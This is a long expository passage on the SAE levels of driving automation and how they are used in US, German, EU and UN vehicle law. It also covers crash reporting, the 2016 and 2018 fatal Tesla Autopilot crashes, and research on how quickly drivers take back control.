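The questions above concern the system's design, and watching the car cannot fully answer them. Suppose an engineer follows a Level 2 car and a Level 3 car along a quiet motorway for an hour. Both steer, keep their distance and brake for slower traffic. They differ in whether the driver or the system is supposed to notice an obstacle such as a ladder in the road, but no obstacle appears during that hour. Even if one had appeared and both cars had avoided it, the engineer would not know whether each system was designed to handle the next one. SAE accordingly states that the information needed for the classification "cannot be empirically derived".

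The manufacturer decides a feature's requirements, domain and level, and defines its proper use. SAE adds that the roles follow from the design "in combination with the instructions provided to the user", so the owner's manual is part of the evidence. With this evidence, outsiders can find that a feature contradicts its label, although they cannot prove by testing that it is Level 3. Wendling expects that a company would face serious liability and complaints from competitors if it promised Level 3 but its car alerted anyone who looked away for more than two seconds.

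SAE has no procedure for correcting a false label, so any action depends on regulators, courts and rivals. SAE says that poor performance does not "automatically" change a feature's level, which suggests that enough of it might, but J3016 sets no threshold at which the level must drop. If a Level 5 car failed on a thousand roads, the claim about design intent would be hard to believe, but the standard would still not require a lower level.

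The roles in J3016 are also technical. The standard defines a driver as a person who performs part or all of the driving task, or the fallback, in real time, so a commuter watching a film at Level 3 is not a driver until the handover. SAE warns that words such as "driver" and "operate" may have different meanings in law. A statute can therefore treat the same commuter as the driver throughout the trip without contradicting the standard. Calling the commuter a "fallback-ready user" does not settle whether they owe a legal duty to other road users, or what that duty is.

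A level belongs to a feature, and one car can have features at several levels. SAE gives the example of a car with Level 1 adaptive cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. The driver can also switch everything off and drive at Level 0. To the user, these features engage one after another, even if they share cameras and software. "A Level 4 car" describes this vehicle poorly, because its owner must still drive it to the car park. The exception is a vehicle designed to run only without a driver, which effectively has the same level as its feature.

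After a crash, investigators need to know which feature was engaged at the time, because the car's most advanced feature does not show who was performing the driving task. SAE recommends describing a car as "equipped" with a Level 3 system if it has one, and as "operated" by that system when it is engaged.

A feature also cannot have two levels at once or fall between two. Several suppliers sell unusually capable Level 2 systems as "Level 2-Plus", but Wendling says there are no in-betweens, because the person either has to keep watching or does not. A system that drives by itself except when it "screws up" is Level 2, because the person still has to watch.

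A Level 3 user who falls asleep is still the fallback-ready user, and this rule also follows from design intent. SAE gives a milder example at Level 1, where a driver using adaptive cruise control stops watching the road and so neglects the driver's role but still has it. If sleep ended the Level 3 user's role, the car would no longer fit any level, because the system cannot guarantee the fallback and there would be nobody else to perform it.

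SAE's own definition fits this rule badly. It describes a fallback-ready user as someone who is able to operate the vehicle and "is receptive" to a request to intervene. Level 3 requires the user to be receptive but not to monitor, much as a person can respond to a fire alarm without watching it all day. A user in a deep sleep may not be receptive even in this sense, and so would not meet the definition, although a later clause says that the role continues. The sensible reading is that the definition sets out the user's duties, which the sleeper is failing to perform. A lawyer could still argue either side by quoting only one of the two passages.

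### Test cars with safety drivers

Companies developing driverless cars usually begin testing with a safety driver, who watches the road and takes over when the software makes a mistake. In the 2021 edition, SAE bases the level on the "production design intent", meaning the role the feature will have when finished. A prototype is therefore not Level 2 merely because a test driver supervises it. The 2016 edition had the general rule about design intent but no paragraph on test vehicles.

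Social scientists who study the industry have disputed this, arguing that a car that needs a backup driver to operate safely can be no higher than Level 3 in practice, whatever its makers hope to achieve. Testing such a car brings the hazards of shared driving, including complacency and confusion about who is doing what. Calling it Level 4 draws attention to a future product and away from the backup driver, on whom safety depends today.

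A car with a safety driver would be Level 2, rather than "Level 3 at most", if it were classified by how people are using it today, which SAE doesn't allow. A Level 3 user may read until the car alerts them to take over. A safety driver has to watch constantly and step in unprompted, as a Level 2 driver does, because the software may not detect its own mistakes.

A good argument supports SAE's rule of classifying systems by intent. Without it, the same software could be Level 2 with a safety driver and Level 4 without one. A company could also avoid rules written for automated driving systems by putting an employee behind the wheel and calling the prototype driver assistance. Classifying by intent keeps such a car under those rules while its software is least mature.

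But the critics are right about what other road users need to know. The software and the safety driver together protect a cyclist beside the prototype, and the intended level describes neither how reliable the software is yet nor how alert the driver is. One side is describing what the company is building, and the other how it is operating the car now. A test permit or a crash report could record both. Widen and Koopman's proposed statute similarly treats testing as a separate operating mode, with rules that do not depend on the level the developer hopes to reach.

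## How the levels entered traffic and vehicle law, 2013 to 2022

The SAE levels are voluntary terms, but lawmakers gave them legal force by referring to them. If a rule requires a permit for a vehicle at "Level 3, 4 or 5", a company that classes its feature as Level 2 does not need one. American regulators relied on the level numbers most, while Germany and the European Union drew similar boundaries but described them in words.

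### Washington adopts the SAE levels

NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) replaced the agency's five levels from 2013 with SAE's six. It drew its main distinction between Levels 2 and 3, based on whether the person or the system is "primarily responsible for monitoring the driving environment". It called any vehicle at Level 3 or above a "highly automated vehicle".

The policy was guidance, and under it NHTSA expected manufacturers to classify their own systems using J3016. NHTSA would review the classifications and advise a manufacturer if it disagreed, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. This fits American vehicle law, under which manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards. An automated car with a conventional layout faced no specific federal barrier to sale.

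How humans and software divided the driving also affected whether federal or state government had authority. NHTSA regulates vehicles, while the states regulate human drivers. The law-firm summary *DOT Releases Federal Automated Vehicle Policy* describes a model policy for states under which federal authority becomes exclusive as software replaces the driver at the highest levels.

Systems below the line were still subject to safety law. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced at the same time that NHTSA might recall a semi-autonomous system that failed to allow for an inattentive driver. The line also did not separate cars that suddenly hand back control from cars that do not. The Eno Center for Transportation pointed out that this can happen at Level 2 as well as Level 3.

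NHTSA replaced the policy in 2017 but kept the SAE levels.

### State definitions and California's permits

Several states borrowed the vocabulary of the levels, although NHTSA had written that its guidance was not for states to codify. Nevada's statute cites the standard and defines an autonomous vehicle as one whose automated driving system is designed to function at Level 3, 4 or 5. Texas copied the terms in 2017 but left out the level numbers. Its definition required a system to perform the entire dynamic driving task, and any fallback manoeuvre, without human intervention or supervision. A Level 3 system relies on its user for the fallback, so a Level 3 car could count as autonomous in Nevada but not as automated in Texas.

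California had passed its autonomous vehicle law in 2012, before J3016 existed. The statute covers technology that can drive without "active physical control or monitoring" by a person. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later added the SAE levels in deployment rules that took effect in April 2018. These defined an autonomous vehicle as one that "meets the definition of levels 3, 4, or 5" (*California Code of Regulations*, 2018). The definition excluded driver assistance that cannot drive without a person controlling or monitoring it.

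A company above the threshold needs one of three permits: for testing with a driver, for testing without one, or for deployment, which includes selling the vehicle and charging for rides. According to California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), a company that already has a driverless testing permit must apply to modify it before making the vehicle capable of operating at a different SAE level.

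California's earlier rules adopted J3016 "as may be revised", so a private committee could change the reach of state law by publishing a new edition. The California DMV removed that phrase when it rewrote the rules, which now refer only to the April 2021 text. SAE and ISO are revising the standard, so the legal and engineering definitions may soon differ.

### Full Self-Driving and the incentive to declare Level 2

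In October 2020 Tesla began giving selected customers a version of its Full Self-Driving software that could handle city streets, including turns at junctions, while the owner supervised. When the California DMV asked about the software's status, Tesla's lawyers answered that it was Level 2 and that the final release would be too. The DMV accepted this, so the customers' cars did not need testing permits. Meanwhile Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, were telling the public that its cars would eventually drive themselves without supervision.

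The manufacturer's declared design intent sets the level, which determines whether the state requires a permit. Suppose two companies use identical software that drives well but still makes mistakes.

| | Robotaxi developer | Carmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | A taxi without a driver | Help for a driver who supervises |
| SAE level | 4 | 2 |
| Who supervises it now | A test driver authorised by the company | Any licensed customer |
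| California permit | Required | Not required |
| Safety case for the DMV, under the 2026 rules | Required | Not required |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The carmaker avoids having to present one to the DMV, although the people supervising its system have less training and may be far more numerous. In a 2022 blog post, the engineer Philip Koopman called supervising driver assistance "a completely different situation" from serving as an untrained test driver for an autonomous vehicle.

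The manufacturer can also choose where one feature ends and another begins. Because J3016 grades features, Tesla could present driving on city streets as a complete Level 2 product and unsupervised driving as a separate, later one. A critic would call the first a prototype of the second, and therefore already Level 4. The standard does little to settle the disagreement, because the manufacturer defines both the feature and its level.

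California's older testing rule left another gap. Under it, an employee, contractor or designee of the manufacturer could monitor a test vehicle without changing the vehicle's status, but the rule did not mention a customer doing the same.

In January 2022 the DMV told state legislators that it was reconsidering its position on Tesla, citing videos of dangerous use, federal investigations and the views of outside experts. The rules it adopted in April 2026 address both problems. The monitoring provision in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* refers simply to "a person". The definition of an autonomous vehicle now includes any vehicle "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at Levels 3 to 5, and the DMV may use any relevant information to decide whether a vehicle qualifies. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* gives media sources, demonstrations by the manufacturer and reports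 from other agencies as examples, which resemble the evidence the DMV cited in 2022. The DMV can now weigh an executive's public promises against the company's letters, separately from its action over Tesla's advertising.

A manufacturer could still argue that the new definition excludes a prototype that needs supervision, whatever its purpose. The definition's first sentence requires that the vehicle "is capable of operating" without human control or monitoring, and only the second mentions the goal. The DMV's reading, which includes such prototypes, is better because the words about the goal would otherwise have almost no effect. But the definition would have been clearer if it had applied "capable or designed with the goal" to driving without a human monitor as well, as the DMV's explanation of the 2025 draft did.

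### Should a declaration decide whether a permit is needed?

Widen and Koopman argue that Tesla misapplied J3016. If a prototype has the same level as the finished feature, and Tesla's stated goal is a car that drives itself, then the software on customers' cars is an automated driving system under test. On this view, the DMV should not have accepted the Level 2 label.

Koopman also objects to the threshold itself. In the 2022 post, Koopman predicted "abuse of Level 2/2+ designations to evade regulation" and advised governments not to write SAE levels into safety rules at all. *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024) is more pragmatic, since pending bills already used the levels. It proposes a new category, Level 2+, for Level 2 features that can also turn at an intersection or take a motorway exit. Regulators would treat it like Level 3. Because people monitor automation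 poorly, Koopman wants the car to keep everyone safe until the driver has had time to re-engage, which might take 10 or 30 seconds or longer.

The best reply to these criticisms is that a permit rule needs a criterion that people can assess before deployment, and crash records only accumulate afterward. If the threshold depended on how well the software drove, a manufacturer improving its driver assistance might cross it without knowing when. Engineering requirements and user instructions record design intent from the start.

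This is a good argument against waiting for crash data, but neither it nor the practice of self-certification shows that the manufacturer's declaration should settle the matter. NHTSA can buy a car and test whether its brakes meet a federal standard, but it cannot test what the designers intended. Koopman's criterion can also be checked in advance, since anyone with access to the car can see whether it turns at junctions. The weakness of his proposal is that lawmakers would have to rewrite at least some of the duties, because rules for Level 3 assume a user who may look away, while a Level 2+ driver must keep watching. Companies might also remove the ability to turn from their products to avoid the extra regulation.

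Design intent works better as one of several triggers for the permit requirement. California has moved in that direction, although its definition still depends on the SAE levels.

### Germany describes the functions

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in June 2017 to allow "highly or fully automated" driving functions, terms that BASt had used in its 2012 levels. The Act does not use SAE numbers. Section 1a requires the equipment, among other things, to perform the driving task in compliance with traffic law, let the driver override it at any time, recognise when the driver needs to take over, and request this with enough time to spare.

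The manufacturer must make a binding declaration in the system description that the car meets these conditions. Germany relies on a declaration too, but its declaration covers functions that an expert can examine after a crash. The car also needs technical approval.

Section 1b lets the driver turn away from the traffic and the controls. The driver must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive, and take over without delay if the system signals them to or if it is obvious from the circumstances that the system can no longer be used as intended. The person who activates the function, whom SAE calls the fallback-ready user, is still legally the driver.

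The 2017 amendment also raised the Act's cap on no-fault compensation for deaths and injuries caused by the use of an automated function, from 5 million to 10 million euros. Victims can therefore claim more without having to prove whether the person or the machine was at fault.

A second amendment, in July 2021, allowed vehicles to operate without a driver. It defines an autonomous vehicle as one that can perform the driving task without a driver in a defined operating area. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and the authority responsible under state law approves the area. A technical supervisor, who need not be on board, must be able to deactivate the vehicle and authorise certain manoeuvres. This description is close to Level 4, but an operator cannot get permission by declaring a level.

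### The UN reference document and the EU's approval rules

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted a reference document on automated driving in 2018. It classified systems mainly by whether the driver or the system monitors the road, and listed the SAE levels for comparison. UNECE's *Proposal for the Definitions of Automated Driving under WP.29* (2018) records that delegates amended the draft to say its principles "may be treated as guidelines" for new regulations, and left the placement of some functional categories for later consideration. The document gave negotiators shared terms but imposed no duties on manufacturers. UN Regulation 157, which followed in 2020, does not mention SAE levels, and Koopman considers that a strength.

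The European Union wrote binding rules for vehicles that need no driver supervision. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of automated driving systems in "fully automated vehicles". It leaves systems that may hand control back to a driver to UN Regulation 157. Its articles define the scope by use, without SAE numbers:

- carrying passengers or goods in a predefined area;
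- carrying them on a predefined route with fixed start and end points;
- automated valet parking in predefined facilities.

As adopted, the regulation allows a vehicle with a driver's seat to change between manual and fully automated driving only at a standstill. This excludes a Level 4 motorway feature that the driver switches on at speed. People on board or at a remote station may help the vehicle in specified ways, such as confirming a manoeuvre while it is stationary, but they "shall not drive" it, which rules out remote driving by joystick.

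The manufacturer describes the system and its operational design domain, and must state that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risks. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall level of risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Approval authorities or their technical services then assess whether the system meets the technical requirements.

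This approach reduces the incentive to declare a lower level. A carmaker in Europe that calls its system driver assistance still needs approval, since UN Regulation 171 sets requirements for Level 2. In California the same choice can remove the need for a permit. European manufacturers may still prefer the easier set of tests, so some incentive remains.

### Reporting crashes by level

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems or automated driving systems. The order went to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. NHTSA wanted early warning of safety defects, because crash information from its existing sources arrived late and was inconsistent between manufacturers.

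The agency amended the order in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The 2023 version made some changes the industry had sought and formalised existing practice, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current duties, which took effect that June.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
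| Towed vehicle, but none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, expected to exceed $1,000 | No report | Monthly report |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less | No report | Monthly report in some cases, such as when the vehicle struck something |

The 2025 amendment removed the duty to report a Level 2 crash solely because a vehicle was towed away. It also ended one-day reports and introduced the $1,000 threshold. A drop in reports after June 2025 could therefore reflect the new rules as easily as safer driving.

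NHTSA says it imposes stricter duties for Levels 3 to 5 because these systems perform the whole driving task. It applies the design-intent rule to prototypes, so a test vehicle with a safety operator counts as an automated driving system if its makers intend it to become one. Here too, what a company must report depends on how it classifies its system. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that companies sometimes classified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems under earlier versions of the order, and vice versa.

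In these reports, "engaged" covers any use of the system in the 30 seconds before the crash, and even attempts to switch it on that the car rejected. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than 800 metres in that time. NHTSA chose the period to allow for handovers and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is on. A crash can therefore be listed as "engaged" even if the person was driving at the moment of impact.

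In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA expects about 5,425 initial reports a year for automated driving systems and 3,704 for Level 2. The higher total does not show that automated driving systems are more dangerous. About 2,615 of their reports, or 48%, would be monthly reports on less serious crashes, which Level 2 manufacturers do not have to report. No one can calculate crash rates from the remaining reports either, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel.

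The companies also differ in how much they know about crashes. A car that transmits data can alert its manufacturer to an airbag deployment almost immediately, while another manufacturer may learn of a similar crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. The better-informed company therefore appears to have more crashes. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a means of making "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Reports on Level 2 systems have served that narrower purpose by informing numerous investigations.

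Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the version of the automation feature, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative of the crash, all of which matter greatly for working out what went wrong. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from the redacted records. Autopilot and FSD are both Level 2, so a reader cannot tell from the level which was in use.

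### Which rules still apply in 2026

| Rule | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| NHTSA's 2016 policy | Replaced in 2017, though NHTSA still uses the SAE levels |
| California's permit threshold | In force, with the definition adopted in April 2026 |
| Germany's 2017 and 2021 amendments | Still part of the Road Traffic Act |
| The UN's 2018 reference document | Guidance only; newer UN rules assign duties without level numbers |
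| The EU's 2022 approval rules | In force as amended, with a consolidated text of 24 March 2026 |
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | In force until April 2028 unless NHTSA changes it |

NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the reporting order unchanged and plans to make it a permanent regulation. It is also working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). It is dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in fully automated vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026).

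California's 2026 rules also ended the state's ban on driverless vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued the DMV in August, as CBS News reported in *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026). Days later, Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test autonomous trucks in the state, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026).

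The state permit system could also face a federal challenge. NHTSA says it wants to replace an "onerous patchwork" of state laws, and in February 2026 a House subcommittee took up the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill on federal safety standards for autonomous vehicles. If federal law displaced California's permits, a company's choice between Level 2 and Level 4 would matter less to the DMV but would still determine which crashes the company had to report to NHTSA.

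## What happens when a car hands control back: crashes and experiments since 2016

American rules are less strict for Level 2 systems because the driver must watch the road. In two fatal Tesla crashes, in 2016 and 2018, the drivers were not watching while using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 combination of adaptive cruise control and automatic steering. Neither car warned its driver in the last seconds before the crash. At Level 2, a driver may need to take control without any request from the car.

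### Joshua Brown, Florida, 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was travelling east in a Tesla Model S on a four-lane highway near Williston, Florida. A lorry coming the other way turned left across his path. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h) and passed underneath, which tore off its roof and killed Brown.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the trip from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. During that time it detected Brown's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

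The car warned Brown seven times with a message to hold the wheel, and six times a chime followed. He evidently responded each time, because the system never reached its second, louder chime. Touching the wheel restarted the sequence. Above 45 mph, the software waited between one and five minutes before the first warning, and Brown's longest stretch without a detected touch lasted nearly six minutes.

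Brown's last recorded action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. The two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. Neither Brown nor the car braked. Tesla had not designed the system to recognise traffic crossing its path, and the NTSB found that no Level 2 technology of the time could do this reliably.

The owner's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, which vehicles enter and leave by ramps. The road near Williston had ordinary junctions. The software let Brown use Autopilot there anyway and would have allowed speeds up to 90 mph.

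The NTSB named the probable causes as the lorry driver's failure to give way and Brown's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It said Autopilot's design also contributed, because it "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task". The investigators could not establish why he was inattentive.

NHTSA had closed its own investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, and reported that the systems had performed as designed. That finding is compatible with the NTSB's conclusion, because the NTSB objected to the design itself.

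### Walter Huang, California, 2018

Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving a Tesla Model X south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View on the morning of 23 March 2018. At a left-hand exit, a paved triangle separates the exit lane from the main lanes and ends in a concrete barrier. The car steered into the triangle and hit the crash cushion in front of the barrier at about 71 mph (114 km/h). Huang died in hospital.

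The timeline below comes from the NTSB's preliminary findings, as reported by The Truth About Cars (*NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating at Time of Fatal Mountain View*, 2018), Carscoops and Carrushome (*NTSB releases preliminary report on fatal Model X crash*).

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 minutes 55 seconds | Autopilot began its last continuous period of use |
| More than 15 minutes | The car gave the last of two visual alerts and one audible alert |
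| Final 60 seconds | The car detected Huang's hands on the wheel three times, for 34 seconds in total |
| 8 seconds | The car was following another vehicle at about 65 mph |
| 7 seconds | The car began to steer left |
| Final 6 seconds | The car detected no hands on the wheel |
| Final 3 seconds | The car sped up from 62 to 70.8 mph without braking |

The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, concludes that Autopilot steered into the triangle because of its limitations. Huang did not respond because he relied too much on the system and was distracted, probably by a game on his phone. Ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash. His injuries were worse because the state had not repaired the crash cushion after an earlier crash damaged it.

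*Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) quotes Tesla's statement that the crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention "despite the car providing multiple warnings to do so". Tesla is probably right about his inattention, but its mention of warnings is misleading, because they came more than a quarter of an hour before the crash and had nothing to do with the barrier. An engineer quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Tesla Autopilot System Warned Driver to Put Hands on Wheel* was struck that the car gave no warning as it drove straight at the barrier.

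### Which safeguards might have helped

After Brown's death, the NTSB recommended that carmakers prevent Level 2 systems from working in conditions they were not built for, and find a better way to detect whether the driver is engaged. It considered pressure on the steering wheel a poor measure because driving is mainly a visual task and a driver can hold the wheel without looking up. Huang's crash supports this more clearly than Brown's, since Huang's hands were on the wheel for over half of the final minute before the crash.

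The table applies three safeguards to both crashes. The 15-second limit comes from a UN rule for lane-keeping systems that the NTSB expected to take effect in 2018. The rule also required the system to switch off after a minute without hands on the wheel.

| Safeguard | Brown | Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot works only on limited-access roads | It would not have worked where he crashed | No effect, because he was on a motorway |
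| A warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel | Earlier and more frequent warnings | No warning triggered by the final six seconds |
| A camera that checks where the driver is looking | Might have detected his inattention | Might have detected that he was looking at a phone |

Only the camera might have helped in both cases, and even then the driver would have had to respond in time. In 2020 the NTSB asked federal agencies to set a performance standard for driver-monitoring systems and require them. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, told the hearing on Huang's crash that it was time to stop enabling drivers "to pretend that they have driverless cars", according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Board Hits Tesla Autopilot Design, Regulator’s ‘Misguided’ Approach* (2020).

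NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* reports that safety drivers in test vehicles, like private owners, can become complacent. A safety driver was behind the wheel of the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018.

These investigations explain how supervision failed, but they don't show how often it fails, because nobody investigates the trips on which a driver looks up in time. In 2017 the NTSB noted that regulators still needed data on how far people drove with such systems switched on.

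### How quickly drivers respond to a request

In most experiments the car tells the driver to take over, which makes the situation easier than Brown's or Huang's. Earlier research had concentrated on emergencies, but in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, engineers at the University of Southampton, studied requests that were not urgent, such as a planned exit from a motorway.

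Eriksson and Stanton put 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a driving simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), with and without a distracting task. The participants took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and distracted drivers took longer (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017). At that speed, a car covers about 59 metres in 1.9 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. They concluded that designers should allow for the whole range of times, not just the average.

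Nothing forced the participants to hurry, so the longest time, 25.7 seconds, may be more than that driver needed. But the requests to take over came after only 30 to 45 seconds, which gave participants little time to become absorbed in anything else, and a commuter halfway through a film might be slower.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, almost all of which used simulators. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The highest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it too partly reflects how long people chose to take.

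Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing a task that required looking away from the road. Age had no consistent effect.

Several of these findings are discouraging for real traffic, where a driver's first takeover request will come without the practice that helped participants, and quite possibly while the driver is holding a phone. The analysis also used averages, which hide the slowest drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, and that their data covered how quickly drivers took over, but not how well.

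### Touching the controls and understanding the road

In a takeover, the driver looks up, puts hands and feet on the controls, works out what is happening, decides what to do and does it. These stages can overlap, and studies have stopped timing takeovers at different points.

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and distinguished two common meanings of "the start of manual driving". One is physical readiness, such as putting a hand back on the wheel. This takes about the same time in different situations, perhaps because it is largely a reflex. The other is the first deliberate input, which researchers usually record when the driver turns the wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

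The time drivers take to make a deliberate input depends more on the traffic. In one experiment covered by the review, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

Even a deliberate input does not prove that the driver understands the situation. Someone can brake without knowing that a van is close behind, or steer away from an obstacle without checking the next lane. Sensors on the wheel and pedals cannot record when the driver understands the situation. Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment suggests that understanding is what full automation impairs most.

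A driver therefore needs more time than the response itself takes. The "time budget" is the time between the request to take over and the point at which the automation reaches its limit. In another experiment in the review, drivers at 60 km/h had budgets of 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds. Their average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, but the researchers recommended a budget of 15 seconds.

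Across ten experiments, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average recommended margin of another 6 seconds. These averages are only a rough guide, because the experiments used different speeds, tasks and standards of success. The most common time budget in the literature is 7 seconds, but one of the studies that used it found that drivers had poor awareness of the situation.

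Giving drivers more time to take over is not always better, because they may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore favour a time budget that varies with the driver and the situation, set at the predicted takeover time plus a margin. The car would have to predict how long the driver will take before it makes the request, and the measures of attention and mental state that would help most are still at an early stage.

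### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, normally requires at least ten seconds between the transition demand and the start of an automatic stop. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the system must make the demand early enough to stop the car before reaching that point. For an unplanned event, it must make the demand as soon as it detects the event.

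The distance covered is the speed in kilometres per hour, divided by 3.6 to convert it to metres per second, then multiplied by the time in seconds. The last row of the table is for a car that keeps a constant speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit under the regulation.

| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in metres per second | 16.7 | 36.1 |
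| Distance in 2.72 seconds, the average takeover time | 45 m | 98 m |
| Distance in 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Distance from the demand to a standstill | 201 m | 524 m |

The stop takes about 14 seconds in total from 60 km/h and 19 seconds from 130 km/h. A driver as slow as the slowest in the Southampton experiment would therefore find the car already stopped, possibly in a motorway lane.

Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time and longer than many of the time budgets researchers have recommended, but it leaves less margin for people who respond slowly or face a complicated scene. Koopman (2021), in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles*, considered it clearly too short for complex situations at higher speeds. At the time, the regulation covered only traffic-jam speeds, but it kept the ten-second minimum when its speed limit later rose.

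Most participants respond within a few seconds, and a longer interval for taking back control generally improves the result up to a point. But the research suggests that no fixed interval will suit every driver, so the outcome for those who miss it matters a great deal. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst who contributed to MacRae and Khan (2023), *SAE J3016 Fifty shades of gray from L2 to L3*, takes the research to suggest that no interval would be reasonable, which overstates the evidence.

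### Can a driver be ready without paying attention?

Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, who co-authored the 1978 scale, criticised Level 3 mainly because a user who is neither driving nor watching the road must grasp the situation immediately when the system hands over control. In his slides from the University of Tsukuba, Inagaki asks what happens if the driver does not react. Because the system determines the timing of the handover, nothing guarantees that the person can respond.

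They compare ways of designing the request. Suppose two cars give the driver the same warning and the same amount of time to take over. The first switches its system off when the time runs out, whether or not the driver has taken over. The second keeps its system on until the driver takes over, and tries to stop safely if that doesn't happen.

The two designs do equally well if the driver responds. If the driver does not, the first car is left with nobody controlling it, while the second stops automatically. The second design is therefore better overall if drivers sometimes fail to respond and stopping is better than leaving the car uncontrolled. Its expected advantage is proportional to the probability that the driver does not respond.

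The calculation assumes that drivers are equally likely to respond in both cars. Some may not bother to respond if they know the car will stop by itself. That would reduce the advantage of the second design, but only a large change in behaviour would outweigh the danger of an uncontrolled car in traffic.

Inagaki and Sheridan concluded that Level 3, as SAE defined it in 2016, was incomplete because it did not require the better design. They suggested either changing the definition or adding a level between 3 and 4. Regulation 157 did neither, but it made the automatic stop compulsory, so their objection applies much less to a car approved under the regulation than to one that meets only the minimum in J3016.

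The objection remains strong for failures that occur without a request to take over, such as the burst tyre that J3016 expects a Level 3 user to notice. Koopman points out that people sometimes drive on with a flat tyre or smoke pouring from the engine, even when they are supposed to be paying attention. Someone absorbed in a film is likely to do worse. It is reasonable to expect a person who is not watching the road to answer an alarm, but much less reasonable to expect them to recognise a fault that does not trigger one.

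### Do the levels ask for something people cannot do?

Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga, who had studied automation in aviation and military operations, mainly criticize Level 2. At this level, the driver gets whatever tasks are left over, including deciding when it is appropriate to use the system and taking over immediately. They compare this to a two-person team in which only one member has the instructions. The other must finish the job without warning if the first cannot, and takes all the blame if the team fails.

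Canellas and Haga argue that crashes such as Huang's were foreseeable. Researchers had known since the 1950s that people cannot monitor a machine reliably for long, and Bainbridge had predicted in 1983 that better automation would make the problem worse. Foreseeability matters in law because a designer may be liable for leaving out a precaution if scientists already knew that its absence was linked to that kind of accident. They also call the vehicle designs and the deaths "symptoms of a larger failed system", meaning the automation levels themselves.

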